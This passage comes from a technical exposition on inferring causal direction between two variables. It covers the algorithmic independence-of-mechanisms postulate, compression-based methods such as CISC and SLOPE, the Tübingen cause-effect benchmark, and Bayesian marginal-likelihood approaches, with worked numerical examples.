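Structure isn't always enough to make the causal factorization shorter, either. Suppose X is normally distributed with variance 2, and Y is X plus independent normal noise with variance 3. Then Y has variance 5, and X equals 0.4 times Y plus noise with variance 1.2. Knowing the 0.4 and the 1.2 doesn't help you guess the 5, because any other variance for Y would also make X and Y jointly normal. Janzing and Steudel show in general that for such pairs $P(X|Y)$ doesn't help describe $P(Y)$.

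In most other cases where Y is a function of X plus independent noise, $P(X|Y)$ determines $P(Y)$ except for a few numbers, such as the slope of the function at a single point. The reverse factorization then repeats almost the whole description of $P(Y)$. When the variables take m values, with m prime and addition that wraps around, Janzing and Steudel prove that the factors share at least $K(P(Y))-2\log_2 m$ bits, up to a constant. For 101 values, the subtracted term is about 13 bits, whereas an arbitrary $P(Y)$ takes about 1,000 bits to describe at the accuracy above. Janzing and colleagues therefore advise rejecting Y as the cause when $P(Y)$ has a long description. The argument is weak if $P(Y)$ is as simple as a single bell curve.

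Factors estimated from observed frequencies, unlike the true probabilities, share information even in the causal direction. For example, if 13 people in a sample sleep well, every observed frequency among good sleepers is a whole number divided by 13, so the table of conditional frequencies reveals how many good sleepers there were. Janzing and Schölkopf's remedy is to estimate $P(Y|X)$ from a subsample in which every value of X occurs equally often, so that the subsample contains almost no information about $P(X)$. If this estimate still shares substantial information with the estimate of $P(X)$, X → Y is wrong.

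### Effects that cancel

The postulate also supports faithfulness, an assumption that older methods of causal discovery make separately. Faithfulness means that the distribution contains no independences beyond those that the causal graph implies. Suppose that each weekly hour of exercise makes people eat 0.5 extra portions of food, that each portion adds 0.4 kg to their weight, and that each hour directly removes 0.2 kg. The two effects cancel because 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so exercise and weight are independent even though exercise affects weight by two routes. The distribution is therefore unfaithful to the graph.

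The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation has probability zero if nature draws such numbers at random from a continuous range. Lemeire and Dirkx argued from description length instead. The mechanism for weight contains the 0.4 and the −0.2, and dividing 0.2 by 0.4 gives the 0.5 in the mechanism for food. The two mechanisms therefore share information, so the graph violates the postulate. An incorrect graph, in which exercise and weight both affect food and neither affects the other, fits the same distribution with five numbers instead of six, ignoring the averages. Applying the postulate to a population with real cancellation would therefore lead to the wrong graph.

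Exact cancellation rarely happens by accident, but it is common in regulated systems. A thermostat, for example, makes the indoor temperature independent of the weather, even though the weather directly affects it. The postulate also can't exclude cancellations between simple numbers. If the two effects along the indirect route are both 1 and the direct effect is −1, the repetition adds only a few bits, which may fall within the additive constant.

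### From single objects to distributions

Janzing and Schölkopf present the postulate as part of a more general theory about individual objects. Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be strings that describe objects, such as texts or genomes, and let $pa_j^*$ be the shortest program for the direct causes of $x_j$. The algorithmic Markov condition is

$$K(x_1,\dots,x_n)\stackrel{+}{=}\sum_j K(x_j\mid pa_j^*)$$

The algorithmic Markov condition is equivalent to requiring that, given the shortest description of its direct causes, an object shares no information with anything that isn't one of its effects. The condition follows from a model in which a short program computes each object from its direct causes and an input of its own, and all the inputs are algorithmically independent.

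The condition can reveal a causal direction without any probabilities. In one of their examples, a source always emits the same patternless string, and a machine cuts some digits off one end or the other. This is like an unreliable copier that reproduces a long document twice, losing the last page the first time and the first page the second time. If the copies had come first and each "original" derived from its own copy, anyone who already had the second copy would learn nothing more about the first copy from the second original. But the second original contains the first page, which the first copy has and the second copy lacks, so two observations are enough to reject this causal direction.

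Applying the algorithmic Markov condition to distributions requires treating $P(X)$ and $P(Y|X)$ as objects too. Liang and colleagues argue that the postulate doesn't follow from the condition. K applies to strings, and one can write the same distribution as many different strings, such as a table, a formula or a program, so a statement about strings doesn't automatically apply to distributions.

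*Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* (2025) formalizes the missing step by adding the mechanisms to the graph as extra nodes with no causes of their own. The algorithmic Markov condition then implies that the mechanisms are independent and that, given a variable's direct causes and its own mechanism, no other mechanism helps to compress its value. This states the assumption clearly, but drawing a mechanism as a node without causes already assumes that nothing links it to the other mechanisms. One can also define K of a distribution as the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities, whatever form the program takes. That makes K well defined, but the postulate remains a separate assumption.

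Liang and colleagues also give an example in which the postulate seems too strict. Let X follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and let Y given X follow a normal distribution with mean X and the same $\sigma$. Both mechanisms contain $\sigma$, so describing them separately wastes $K(\sigma)$ bits, and under the postulate we must reject X → Y. The reverse factorization also contains $\sigma$ twice, since Y has variance $2\sigma^2$ and X given Y has variance $\sigma^2/2$, so we would have to reject both directions and look for a hidden link.

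If $\sigma$ had a hundred patternless digits, it would be reasonable to look for a link, because something must have put the same digits in both places. One physical quantity, such as laboratory temperature, could cause the noise in both measurements. But that would hardly show that X doesn't cause Y.

The difficulty is more serious in systems where one law acts repeatedly. If the weather changes from day to day by a fixed rule, a program needs to store the rule only once, but the postulate's sum counts it once per day, so the true graph fails the postulate, as Janzing and Schölkopf acknowledge. They add that in a stationary process, whose probabilities are the same every day, the forward rule determines the backward rule, so choosing the shorter direction doesn't reveal which way time runs.

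The direction does show in a process with a definite start. Suppose a particle starts at position 100 and at each step moves one position right with probability q and one left otherwise. If it is at 104 after ten steps, it has moved right seven times and left three times, so the chance that its last step was to the right is 7 in 10, whatever q is. The backward rule thus depends on the starting position z but not on q. The forward description takes $K(z)+K(q)$ bits. The backward one takes $2K(z)+K(q)$, because the distribution of the final position depends on both z and q, and the backward rule includes z again.

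Liang and colleagues' other objection is that the postulate concerns the description length of a distribution, while someone who wants to compress has a dataset. If both directions use the true distribution, the data take the same number of bits either way, so including them doesn't change which direction is shorter. With few data, however, a cruder distribution may give the shortest total, and the best crude distribution for X → Y need not be the best for Y → X. The computable scores that researchers use in practice count the bits for both the distribution and the data.

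### Constants and the choice of language

Every equation here ignores a constant that can be as long as a program that translates one programming language into another. Such a translator can easily take thousands of bits, while the whole health and sleep example takes about 30. Liang and colleagues point out that one could choose a universal machine on which a particular small program is one bit long. For any single small distribution, one can therefore choose a language in which the reverse factorization is shorter.

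The constant also includes the bits needed to specify the graph. There are about $4\times10^{18}$ possible causal graphs over ten variables, so specifying one can take about 62 bits, more than it takes to describe many simple mechanisms. Janzing and Schölkopf treat the number of variables as fixed and leave open how much shared information should count against a graph, a choice they compare to the cutoff in a statistical test. In the string example, the advantage of the causal factorization grows with n and eventually exceeds any constant. With two variables and a handful of parameters known to ordinary accuracy, the advantage may never exceed the constant.

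Fixing a computable code avoids uncomputable lengths, but the choice of code then matters even more. Liang and colleagues describe a code that stores every joint distribution as a complete table with the same number of bits per entry. At 10 bits per entry, every distribution of health and sleep quality takes 40 bits. No distribution is simpler than any other under this code, so the shortest total description is the one that fits best. A code that stores separate tables for the factors can favour some graphs over others. Liang and colleagues conjecture that a good code would rank distributions in the same order as some universal machine, but nobody can check this in general because K is uncomputable.

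## Finding causal direction by compressing a single dataset

The postulate suggests a simple way to work out which of two variables is the cause. Encode the data as all the X values followed by the Y values given X, then encode the same data again with Y first. The variable that comes first in the shorter code is the likelier cause. Marx and Vreeken (2021), in *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect*, write the length of the code with X first as

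$$L_{X\to Y}=L(M_X)+L(M_{Y|X})-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\log_2 M_X(x_i)+\log_2 M_{Y|X}(y_i\mid x_i)\big)$$

Here $M_X$ is a model of how X is distributed, and $M_{Y|X}$ is a model of how Y depends on X. The negated sum over the n observed pairs gives the two data terms, the bits needed to encode the X values and then the Y values under these models. The two model terms stand in for the uncomputable $K(P(X))$ and $K(P(Y|X))$. To calculate them, a researcher fixes a class of models in advance, such as all straight lines with three-digit coefficients, and counts the bits needed to pick one member.

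### Whether the comparison follows from the postulate

Janzing and Schölkopf sketched nearly the same comparison in 2008 but doubted that it could be derived from their algorithmic Markov condition. The postulate concerns distributions rather than datasets, and including the data can even remove the difference between the two directions. If $x^*$ and $y^*$ are the shortest programs for the strings x and y, then

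$$K(x)+K(y\mid x^*)\stackrel{+}{=}K(y)+K(x\mid y^*)$$

so an ideal compressor would need equally many bits in either order.

In the example of the two humps and the S-curve, the description that starts with Y states the midpoint 10 twice, once for the humps and once for the S-curve. But a decoder that already has a large sample of Y values can estimate the midpoint from them, so the code need not state it again. The wrong order gives a longer description only if the code has to describe the S-curve without using the Y values. Marx and Vreeken therefore advise that the code for a conditional model should not depend on the data of the variable it conditions on.

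Their theorem concerns codes that follow this rule and use the true distributions. Describing those distributions takes $K(P_X)+K(P_{Y|X})$ bits. For the outcomes x and y themselves, the average length is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[K(x\mid P_X)+K(y\mid x,P_{Y|X})\big]\stackrel{+}{=}H(P_{XY})$$

The right-hand side is the entropy of the joint distribution, the average number of bits per observation under the best possible code. The proof uses the known result that the shortest program for an outcome, given its distribution, has an average length equal to the entropy, up to a constant. The entropy is the same in both directions, so it cancels, leaving the inequality between $K(P_X)+K(P_{Y|X})$ and $K(P_Y)+K(P_{X|Y})$ that the postulate implies.

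The theorem assumes the postulate, so it can't be used as evidence for it. It also assumes no hidden common causes or causal loops, and that X and Y take finitely many values with rational probabilities. In practice, the hardest assumption to meet is that the code uses the true distributions. Fitted models approach the true distributions as the sample grows only if the chosen class contains them. If it doesn't, the data terms no longer cancel. With 1,000 observations, a model that uses a tenth of a bit more than necessary per observation in one direction adds 100 bits, which may be more than the whole description of a simple mechanism.

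### Stochastic complexity for discrete data

The number of bits for a model also depends on how one chooses to write the model down. Budhathoki and Vreeken (2017), in *Causal Inference by Stochastic Complexity*, avoid this choice with a code that covers a whole class of models at once. For n observations $x^n$ of a variable with m possible values, of which value j occurs $h_j$ times, the code length is

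$$S(x^n)=n\log_2 n-\sum_{j=1}^{m}h_j\log_2 h_j+\log_2 R(m,n)$$

The first two terms give the length of the data under the frequencies that fit them best. The last term is a penalty for choosing those frequencies after seeing the data. $R(m,n)$ is the sum, over every possible dataset of size n, of the probability that the dataset's own best-fitting frequencies assign to it. For two coin tosses, the sum is 1 for two heads, 1 for two tails and a quarter for each of the two mixed results, so R is 2.5 and the penalty is $\log_2 2.5$, or about 1.3 bits. No other code has a smaller worst-case excess over the length under the best-fitting frequencies.

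To encode Y given X, the method groups the observations by their X value and adds up the code lengths of the Y values in each group. For 100 people with exactly the percentages in the health and sleep example, the data terms come to 153.3 bits in both directions. With health first, the penalties are 3.72 bits for the 100 health values, 3.57 for the 80 healthy people and 2.65 for the 20 unhealthy ones, about 9.9 in total. With sleep first, the groups contain 65 and 35 people and the penalties total about 10.2. The method therefore picks health as the cause, because encoding it first is shorter by about a fifth of a bit.

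This fifth of a bit does not depend on how health and sleep are related, because the data terms are always equal in both directions and the penalties depend only on the group sizes. If we shuffled the sleep values at random among the 100 people, removing any relation to health, the margin would be exactly the same. This holds for any two discrete variables, provided that each group's penalty allows for all the values the other variable can take. The method's decision then depends on how often each value of X and each value of Y occurs, but not on which values occur together.

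The separate frequencies can still be informative. Adding noise to a function of the cause often gives the effect more distinct values than the cause. For 1,000 observations of two variables, one with two equally common values and the other with ten, the code is about 3.5 bits shorter if it encodes the two-valued variable first. But this clue comes from the variables' separate distributions, whereas the postulate concerns information that a mechanism shares with its input.

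Budhathoki and Vreeken tested their method, CISC, on simulated data in which Y was a function of X plus independent noise. They drew X from seven families of distributions, with 1,000 models per family and 1,000 observations per model. In all but one family, CISC did as well as or better than two earlier methods for discrete data. It also gave sensible answers on a few real datasets. For example, it identified the sex of abalones (sea snails) as a cause of their length, diameter and height.

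### SLOPE

For numerical data, Marx and Vreeken (2017), in *Telling Cause from Effect using MDL-based Local and Global Regression*, introduced SLOPE, which describes Y as a function of X plus bell-shaped errors. The function can be linear, quadratic, cubic, exponential or reciprocal. Each coefficient, stored to three digits, takes roughly 20 bits. SLOPE first rescales both variables to the same range and takes the smallest gap between two values of a variable as its resolution τ. The code for X alone treats all values as equally likely, which takes $-n\log_2\tau_X$ bits. If a single function f describes the data, the total is

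$$L_{X\to Y}=-n\log_2\tau_X-n\log_2\tau_Y+L(f)+\frac{n}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\ln 2}+\log_2 2\pi\hat\sigma^2\right)$$

where $\hat\sigma$ is the typical size of the errors in Y. The resolution terms are the same in the other direction, so they cancel. What decides is the length of the function and the size of the errors, and the errors usually matter more. With 1,000 observations, errors that are 10% larger add about 138 bits, as much as seven coefficients.

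The distribution of the presumed cause thus has no influence of its own on the choice of direction, although the postulate gives it the same weight as the mechanism. *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL* (2026) criticizes the leading description-length methods in general for this. It proposes measuring the cause by the number of bits needed to describe it at a level of distortion suited to its distribution, and reports competitive results on real data.

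SLOPE has a second kind of function for X values that occur more than once, such as whole numbers of years. It sorts the Y values that share an X value, spaces them evenly along an interval and fits a curve to them. SLOPE adds such a curve to the model only if it shortens the total code, and all such curves must have the same form. On simulated data with 1,000 observations, SLOPE used none of them when X had 75 or more distinct values, and began to use them consistently at 40. But the code doesn't count the bits needed to undo the sorting. Recording the order of ten values takes about 22 bits, because there are 3.6 million possible orders, so the code length is understated when the presumed cause has many repeated values.

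Marx and Vreeken also test the result for significance. If the data come from one model, the probability that another model fixed in advance compresses them by k bits more is at most $2^{-k}$. Their null hypothesis is a code length halfway between those of the two directions, so a difference of about 20 bits is significant at the 0.001 level. Fitting the models to the same data weakens this guarantee, and a significant difference is evidence of causal direction only if the code suits the data.

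The simulations combined four distributions of X with linear, cubic and reciprocal functions and several kinds of noise, with 100 datasets of 1,000 observations for each combination. SLOPE reached 100% accuracy for most combinations, as did IGCI, an older method that compares the entropies of the two variables.

### The Tübingen pairs

Simulated data favour methods that share the simulator's assumptions, so researchers also test on the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, a collection of real datasets that Joris Mooij and colleagues described in 2016. According to *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (2025), the collection contains 108 pairs whose causal direction experts have judged from subject knowledge, and it is the field's only widely accepted real-world benchmark. Some pairs come from the same source, so researchers usually give each of those less weight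 when they calculate accuracy.

Budhathoki and Vreeken used 95 pairs and got about 67% right, including all 21 with the largest difference in code length. SLOPE reached a weighted accuracy of 82.4% on 98 pairs, against 56% to 71% for its competitors, and made no mistakes on the 32 pairs where its confidence was highest. The version with a single function per pair reached 72.1%, so about ten percentage points came from the extra curves for repeated X values. Marx and Vreeken take this as evidence that SLOPE can handle a broader range of real relations. Leaving the sorting out of the code length may also have helped, if causes in the collection have more repeated values than effects.

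More recent scores are not higher. *FoundCause* (2026) compares twelve methods on 102 pairs. SLOPPY, a successor of SLOPE, has the best weighted accuracy, at 69.8%. FoundCause itself, a neural network trained to infer causal graphs from datasets, scored 68.4%. Without weights, FoundCause scored 76.5% and SLOPPY only 60.3%, just above the 97.5th percentile for random guessing. The choice of weights therefore changes which method looks best, and a gap of one or two points on about 100 pairs is too small to show which method is better.

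The figures of 82.4% and 69.8% also do not show that the methods got worse. *One Ruler* (2026) explains that such figures from different papers are not comparable, because researchers have used between 95 and 108 of the pairs, weighted them differently, sometimes let a method abstain, and sometimes chosen settings after seeing the benchmark results. Its remedy is for one operator to run the methods on the same pairs, with the official weights, no tuning and a forced decision on every pair. The paper also includes a simple compression method without adjustable parameters. That method failed a preregistered test, so the paper treats it as a useful heuristic and not as a clean estimate of the difference in algorithmic information.

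### Original and translated text

Translated text has a known causal direction, because the original exists before its translation. Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, collected six sets of sentence pairs from European Parliament speeches and a news site, each with 15,000 to 81,000 pairs. They measured description length with a prequential code, in which a model fitted to the earlier data encodes the next block. They divided each dataset into ten blocks of increasing size, from 0.1% to 50% of the data, and encoded the first as if every word in the vocabulary were equally likely. They used GPT-2, a language model, to encode text on its own, and a translation model to encode text in one language given the other. The table gives code lengths in thousands of bits.

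| Original → translation | Original alone | Translation given original | Total, original first | Total, translation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English → Spanish | 47 | 2,034 | 2,080 | 2,427 |
| Spanish → English | 113 | 3,290 | 3,403 | 3,590 |
| English → French | 21 | 504 | 524 | 590 |
| French → English | 54 | 705 | 759 | 703 |
| Spanish → French | 58 | 701 | 759 | 811 |
| French → Spanish | 56 | 665 | 721 | 761 |

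The causal order gives the shorter description in five of the six datasets. Jin and colleagues suggest that the exception may be due to the small sample or to grammar and meaning that the two languages share. They know of no reliable significance test for this setting. If each dataset were a coin flip, five or more successes out of six would occur 11% of the time.

More seriously, the numbers are inconsistent. Encoding the Spanish text given the English should never take many more bits than encoding it alone, because the code can ignore the English. Yet the Spanish translations take 106,000 bits alone and 2,034,000 given the English originals. The 47,000 bits for some 81,000 English sentences also come to about half a bit per sentence, which no language model could achieve. So the single-text lengths can't be on the same scale as the conditional ones, and the correct single-text lengths might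 be large enough to change the totals.

With the current numbers, the conditional lengths decide every comparison. Translations are usually easier to predict from originals than originals are from translations, but this is only half of what the postulate is about. For English and French, this difference may reflect the languages more than the causal direction, since French given English is shorter than English given French whichever is the original.

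Jin and colleagues also tested the principle without measuring code lengths. If the distribution of a cause carries no information about the mechanism, extra unlabelled examples of the cause shouldn't help a model predict the effect, whereas extra examples of the effect may help it predict the cause. In published results on language tasks, they found that unlabelled data improved performance by an average of 0.04 points on 55 causal tasks and 1.70 on 50 anticausal ones, a statistically significant difference. Adapting a model to a new kind of text, which should be easier if the mechanism stays the same, improved performance by an average of 5.18 points on 22 causal tasks and 1.26 on 11 anticausal ones. They caution that researchers may have worked harder on some tasks than others and may have published selectively.

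Their controlled experiment used English text and a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. They added noise to whichever text they chose as the effect. Unlabelled data raised the score for predicting the effect by 2 to 4 points and the score for predicting the cause by 38 points. But the models that predicted the cause started from about 8 points, compared with 17 to 19 for the others, so they had more room to improve.

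### Linear relations with bell-shaped noise

Comparing code lengths cannot reveal the direction when both variables are normally distributed and the relation is linear. In the earlier example of such a pair, the noise makes up 60% of the variance in either direction (3/5 for Y and 1.2/2 for X), so after standardization the errors are equally large and the functions equally simple. Finding the direction would require other evidence, such as data from several environments.

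With linear functions, the share of unexplained variance is the same in both directions even when the variables aren't normal. SLOPE fitted a straight line in 54.6% of cases on the Tübingen pairs. Because it rescales variables to the same range, its choice in these cases depends mostly on how large each variable's standard deviation is relative to its range. It tends to treat a variable that fills its range evenly as the cause, and one with most values near the middle and a few far out as the effect. This is a reasonable guess, since a sum of independent influences is usually more bell-shaped than the influences themselves. But a typing error that doubles the range of Y would halve nearly all the rescaled residuals in Y, which could shorten the code for Y given X by several hundred bits in a dataset of 1,000 observations.

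### Sensitivity to the code

In *Distinguishing Cause and Effect via Second Order Exponential Models*, Janzing, Sun and Schölkopf (2009) show that whether data can identify a causal direction depends on the family of models. Their family contains the simplest distributions one can specify with averages, variances and correlations. If all variables can take any real value, it contains the same normal distributions in either order, so it can't identify a direction. If X is binary and Y can be any real number, putting X first gives two bell curves of equal width for Y, one for each value of X. Putting Y first gives one bell curve for Y and an S-curve for the probability of X given Y. Each order takes four parameters, but no distribution fits both unless X and Y are independent, so the data can identify the direction within this family.

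Outside the assumed family, the same comparison can favor the wrong direction. Suppose that Y is the time of day at which people travel, with peaks around 8:00 and 17:00, and X records whether a trip starts before or after noon. The time determines X. A code with X first uses one bit for X and then a narrow bell curve for each half of the day. A code with Y first needs no extra bits for X, but it has to cover both peaks with one wide curve. If each peak has a standard deviation of an hour and a half, the code with X first is about 0.66 bits shorter per trip, and more data only strengthens the wrong conclusion that X causes Y.

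Other methods for finding the direction depend just as much on their assumptions. *Graph Dirichlet Energy for Fitting-Free Bivariate Causal Inference* (2026) reports that RESIT, which assumes additive noise, got all 100 pairs right on one simulated set with additive noise but only 5% right on a set with multiplicative noise. That is much worse than guessing, so the errors must be systematic. On the multiplicative set, IGCI got 11% right when it compared the variables with one reference distribution and 100% when it compared them with a normal one. *Residual-Based Causal Discovery via Pretrained In-Context Quantile Regression* (2026) standardizes both variables by default to avoid bias from their scales, but scaling them differently can reverse the answer.

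Rounding has a similar effect. CISC needs discrete values, and Budhathoki and Vreeken know of no way to group continuous values that provably preserves the causal relation, so they treated every distinct value in the Tübingen data as a category. If one instrument records whole degrees and another records tenths of a metre, the variable with the coarser scale has fewer categories, and the penalties may make it look like the cause.

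### Hidden common causes

CISC and SLOPE both assume that one of the two variables causes the other. Given the numbers of storks and births in a set of countries, they would almost always name one as the cause, even if economic development explains both. A large difference in code length doesn't rule out a hidden common cause, because that cause may affect one variable more smoothly or with less noise than the other. Budhathoki and Vreeken suggest looking for a third variable that shortens the joint description further, as in the example of the patternless string that X and Y both copy, but they leave this to future work.

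A hidden common cause does less harm when X also affects Y. The Tübingen researchers simulated one set of pairs with such confounding and one without. In the comparison that includes RESIT and IGCI, all six methods were at least as accurate on the confounded set (39% to 82%) as on the unconfounded one (37% to 78%). Every pair in both sets has a true causal direction, so these results don't measure how often a method reports a direction where there is none.

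## Finding causal direction by Bayesian marginal likelihood

Bayesian statistics offers another code for comparing the two directions, with no separate description of a fitted model. One chooses a prior, which is a probability distribution over the model's unknown parameters, before seeing the data. One then averages the probability of the data over that prior:

$$p(D\mid M)=\int p(D\mid\theta,M)\,\pi(\theta\mid M)\,d\theta$$

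Here D is the data, M the model, θ its parameters and π the prior. The average is the model's marginal likelihood, also called its evidence. Since a code can describe a dataset of probability p in $-\log_2 p$ bits, the negative logarithm of the marginal likelihood is a code length.

A two-part code needed about 15 bits for the ten coin tosses with nine heads. If every bias of the coin is equally likely in advance, a particular sequence with h heads and t tails has marginal likelihood $h!\,t!/(h+t+1)!$. For nine heads and one tail this is 1/110, which gives a code length of 6.8 bits. This code is shorter because it never states the bias to a precision that ten tosses can't support. A prequential code that forecasts each toss from the earlier ones can achieve exactly the same length.

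Dhir, Power and van der Wilk (2024), in *Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection*, split the logarithm into a term for fit and a term for complexity:

$$\log p(D\mid M)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi(\theta\mid D)}[\log p(D\mid\theta)]-\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(\theta\mid D)\,\|\,\pi(\theta)\big]$$

The first term is the average fit over the parameter values that remain plausible after seeing the data. The second measures how far the data moved our beliefs from the prior. For the ten tosses, the two terms come to 5.4 and 1.4 bits. Because the second term already penalizes complexity, *Bayesian Discovery of Linear Acyclic Causal Models* (2012) gives every causal graph the same prior probability and adds no further penalty for complicated graphs.

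### Independent priors on cause and mechanism

To compare causal directions, we calculate one marginal likelihood for X → Y and another for Y → X. For X → Y, let θ be the parameters of $P(X)$ and φ those of $P(Y|X)$. The independence of mechanisms becomes a condition on the prior:

$$\pi(\theta,\varphi)=\pi(\theta)\,\pi(\varphi)$$

Dhir and colleagues call such a prior separable. Under a separable prior, learning $P(X)$ exactly would not change one's beliefs about $P(Y|X)$. This is a probabilistic counterpart of the claim that $P(X)$ and $P(Y|X)$ share no algorithmic information.

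Geiger and Kern (2025), in *On the Role of Priors in Bayesian Causal Learning*, prove that a separable prior stays separable after updating on data, and that observations of the cause alone then do not change beliefs about the mechanism. They also show that without separability, such observations can change those beliefs. Suppose Y is X plus noise, and the prior gives the mean of X and the mean of the noise a correlation of 0.75. Each mean has prior average 0 and variance 1. If unlimited observations of X alone show that its mean is 1, the expected mean of the noise moves from 0 to 0.75, solely because of the correlation in the prior. In their experiments, such a correlated prior also slowed learning from complete data.

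Flexible models fit equally well in both causal directions because they contain the same distributions. But a prior that is separable in one direction usually isn't separable in the other. The two models then spread their prior probability over those distributions differently, so their marginal likelihoods can differ.

### Eight observations of two binary variables

Suppose X and Y are each 0 or 1. With X first, there are three parameters: the probability that X is 1, and the probability that Y is 1 for each value of X. Give each an independent uniform prior, and do the same with Y first. Let $n_{ab}$ be the number of observations with X = a and Y = b, and let $n_{X0}$, $n_{X1}$, $n_{Y0}$ and $n_{Y1}$ be the totals for each variable. Applying the coin formula once to the X values and once to the Y values in each group gives

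$$p(D\mid X\to Y)=\frac{n_{00}!\,n_{01}!\,n_{10}!\,n_{11}!}{(n+1)!\,(n_{X0}+1)(n_{X1}+1)}$$

The formula for Y → X has the Y totals in place of the X totals, so almost everything cancels in the ratio:

$$\frac{p(D\mid X\to Y)}{p(D\mid Y\to X)}=\frac{(n_{Y0}+1)(n_{Y1}+1)}{(n_{X0}+1)(n_{X1}+1)}$$

In eight observations with $n_{00}=4$, $n_{01}=0$, $n_{10}=2$ and $n_{11}=2$, X is 0 four times and 1 four times, while Y is 0 six times and 1 twice. The marginal likelihoods are 1/94,500 for X → Y and 1/79,380 for Y → X, and their ratio is (7 × 3)/(5 × 5) = 21/25 = 0.84. If we considered both directions equally likely beforehand, X → Y now has a probability of about 46%.

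More data in the same proportions would hardly help. The ratio is 0.75 with 8,000 observations and stays there as we collect more, so the probability of X → Y never falls below about 43%. As with the method CISC, the result depends only on how often each value of X and of Y occurs.

The limit of 0.75 is a ratio of two prior densities, because a large sample determines the joint distribution and leaves only the prior density that each direction assigned to it. Under a uniform prior, the frequency of the cause is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The overall frequency of the effect is a weighted average of its frequencies under the two values of the cause. Each of those also has a uniform prior, so their average tends to lie closer to one half. The method therefore favors the variable whose frequency is further from one half as the cause, which here is Y.

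Dhir and colleagues give a general expression for how often such a comparison goes wrong. If the two directions are equally likely and nature really draws the mechanisms from the chosen priors, the probability of error is

$$P(E)=\frac{1}{2}\Big(1-\mathrm{TV}\big[P(\cdot\mid X\to Y),\,P(\cdot\mid Y\to X)\big]\Big)$$

TV is the total variation distance between the two models' distributions over datasets. It is 0 if they assign every dataset the same probability and 1 if no dataset is possible under both. For two binary variables with uniform priors and unlimited data, the error is $2\ln 2-1$, or about 39%. Random guessing is wrong 50% of the time, so even a correct prior reduces the error by only 11 percentage points.

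### Priors that make the two directions tie

Suppose that we put the uniform prior on the joint table instead, so that all sets of four cell probabilities that add up to 1 are equally likely. (This is a Dirichlet distribution with every parameter equal to 1.) The marginal likelihood is then

$$p(D)=\frac{3!\;n_{00}!\,n_{01}!\,n_{10}!\,n_{11}!}{(n+3)!}$$

which contains no reference to direction. For the eight observations it is 1/69,300 whether we factorize with X first or with Y first. Statisticians call this property score equivalence: causal graphs that no independence test can tell apart get the same score. David Heckerman, Dan Geiger and their colleagues built it into their Bayesian scores for causal graphs in the 1990s, when the aim was to find a graph only up to Markov equivalence.

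The uniform prior on the joint table satisfies the independence of mechanisms in both directions. With X first, it is equivalent to independent priors on three probabilities, with density $6x(1-x)$ for the probability x that X is 1 and uniform densities for the two conditional probabilities. The same holds with Y first. Dhir and colleagues prove that when two models can express the same distributions, their marginal likelihoods agree on every dataset only if each prior is separable in both directions. The uniform prior on the joint table meets this condition, but the three independent uniform priors do not. The theorem shows when the scores can differ, but doesn't guarantee that the higher score belongs to the true direction.

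For linear relations with Gaussian noise, Geiger and Heckerman showed that essentially only the normal-Wishart family of priors is separable in both directions. Other priors can distinguish the directions, but only through the variances of X and Y, so changing the units could reverse the answer. Dhir and colleagues therefore advise standardizing the data first. Using the same prior in both directions then gives a tie for every dataset, as comparing code lengths did.

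### When the evidence grows with the data

The ratio in the binary example stays bounded because both directions have three free parameters and both can represent the true distribution. In large samples, each free parameter adds about $\frac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ bits to the code. In the example of the two humps and the S-curve, the description has three free parameters with X first and five with Y first. The marginal likelihood therefore favours X first by roughly $\log_2 n$ bits, which is about 10 bits for 1,000 observations and 20 for a million, plus a constant that depends on the priors.

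If only one direction can fit the true distribution, the gap instead grows by a fixed amount with every observation. This is how a restriction such as additive noise identifies a direction, and it is also why the code for the travel times favored the wrong direction more strongly as observations accumulated. Dhir and colleagues present their priors as a compromise, because a flexible model risks some error even under ideal conditions but is less likely to exclude the true distribution.

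### A flexible model for numerical data

Their own model generates the cause as $x=g(v)$ and the effect as $y=f(x,w)$, plus a little noise, where v and w are hidden variables with standard normal distributions. The prior on f and g is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that makes smooth ones more probable than jagged ones. Because w is an input to f, the random variation in y can change in size and shape as x changes, which a model with only additive noise doesn't allow. The model for the other direction is the same with X and Y exchanged.

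In datasets drawn from this prior, a single value of the effect often corresponds to several separate clusters of cause values, because a curve that rises and falls has one height at each point but can reach the same height at several points. The two directions therefore generate visibly different data. Dhir and colleagues drew 100 datasets of 1,000 observations each from the model and estimated the probability of error to be 0, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

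The marginal likelihood of this model cannot be calculated exactly, so Dhir and colleagues maximize a lower bound on it, starting from 20 random points and keeping the best result. They also choose the settings that control the smoothness of the curves by maximizing this bound, instead of averaging over them as a fully Bayesian method would.

They tested the model on five collections of cause-effect pairs and measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC) rather than accuracy, with 50 corresponding to guessing and 100 to a perfect ranking of the pairs by direction. The table also gives results for comparing only the first factors, $P(X)$ against $P(Y)$, or only the conditionals.

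| Collection | Full marginal likelihood | First factor only | Conditional only | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE-Cha (real and simulated) | 81.9 | 44.5 | 61.5 | 78.6 |
| CE-Multi (several kinds of noise) | 97.7 | 23.3 | 89.7 | 96.0 |
| CE-Net (random neural networks) | 98.9 | 42.6 | 70.3 | 94.3 |
| CE-Gauss (random smooth functions) | 89.3 | 83.1 | 21.7 | 91.8 |
| Tübingen pairs (real) | 78.3 | 75.7 | 36.2 | 76.6 |

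The full score was best on four of the five collections. On CE-Gauss, three earlier methods did better, including one that assumes additive noise. That method scored 25.5 on CE-Multi, whereas the flexible model never scored below 78. On separate data with purely additive noise, the flexible model scored 100, the same as a model that assumes such noise, so the extra flexibility did not lower its score there.

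The advantage on the Tübingen pairs is too small to mean much, because with 99 pairs an AUC near 78 has a standard error of roughly five points. The quality of the approximation may matter as much as the prior. GPI, an earlier method that fits a similar model differently, scored 73.8 on CE-Multi, 24 points lower than the newer method.

The columns for the separate factors show that neither is reliable alone. On CE-Multi, the first factors favor the wrong direction and the conditionals favor the right one, while on CE-Gauss it is the reverse. This experiment and the postulate of independent mechanisms both support using the sum of the two.

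### When the prior is wrong

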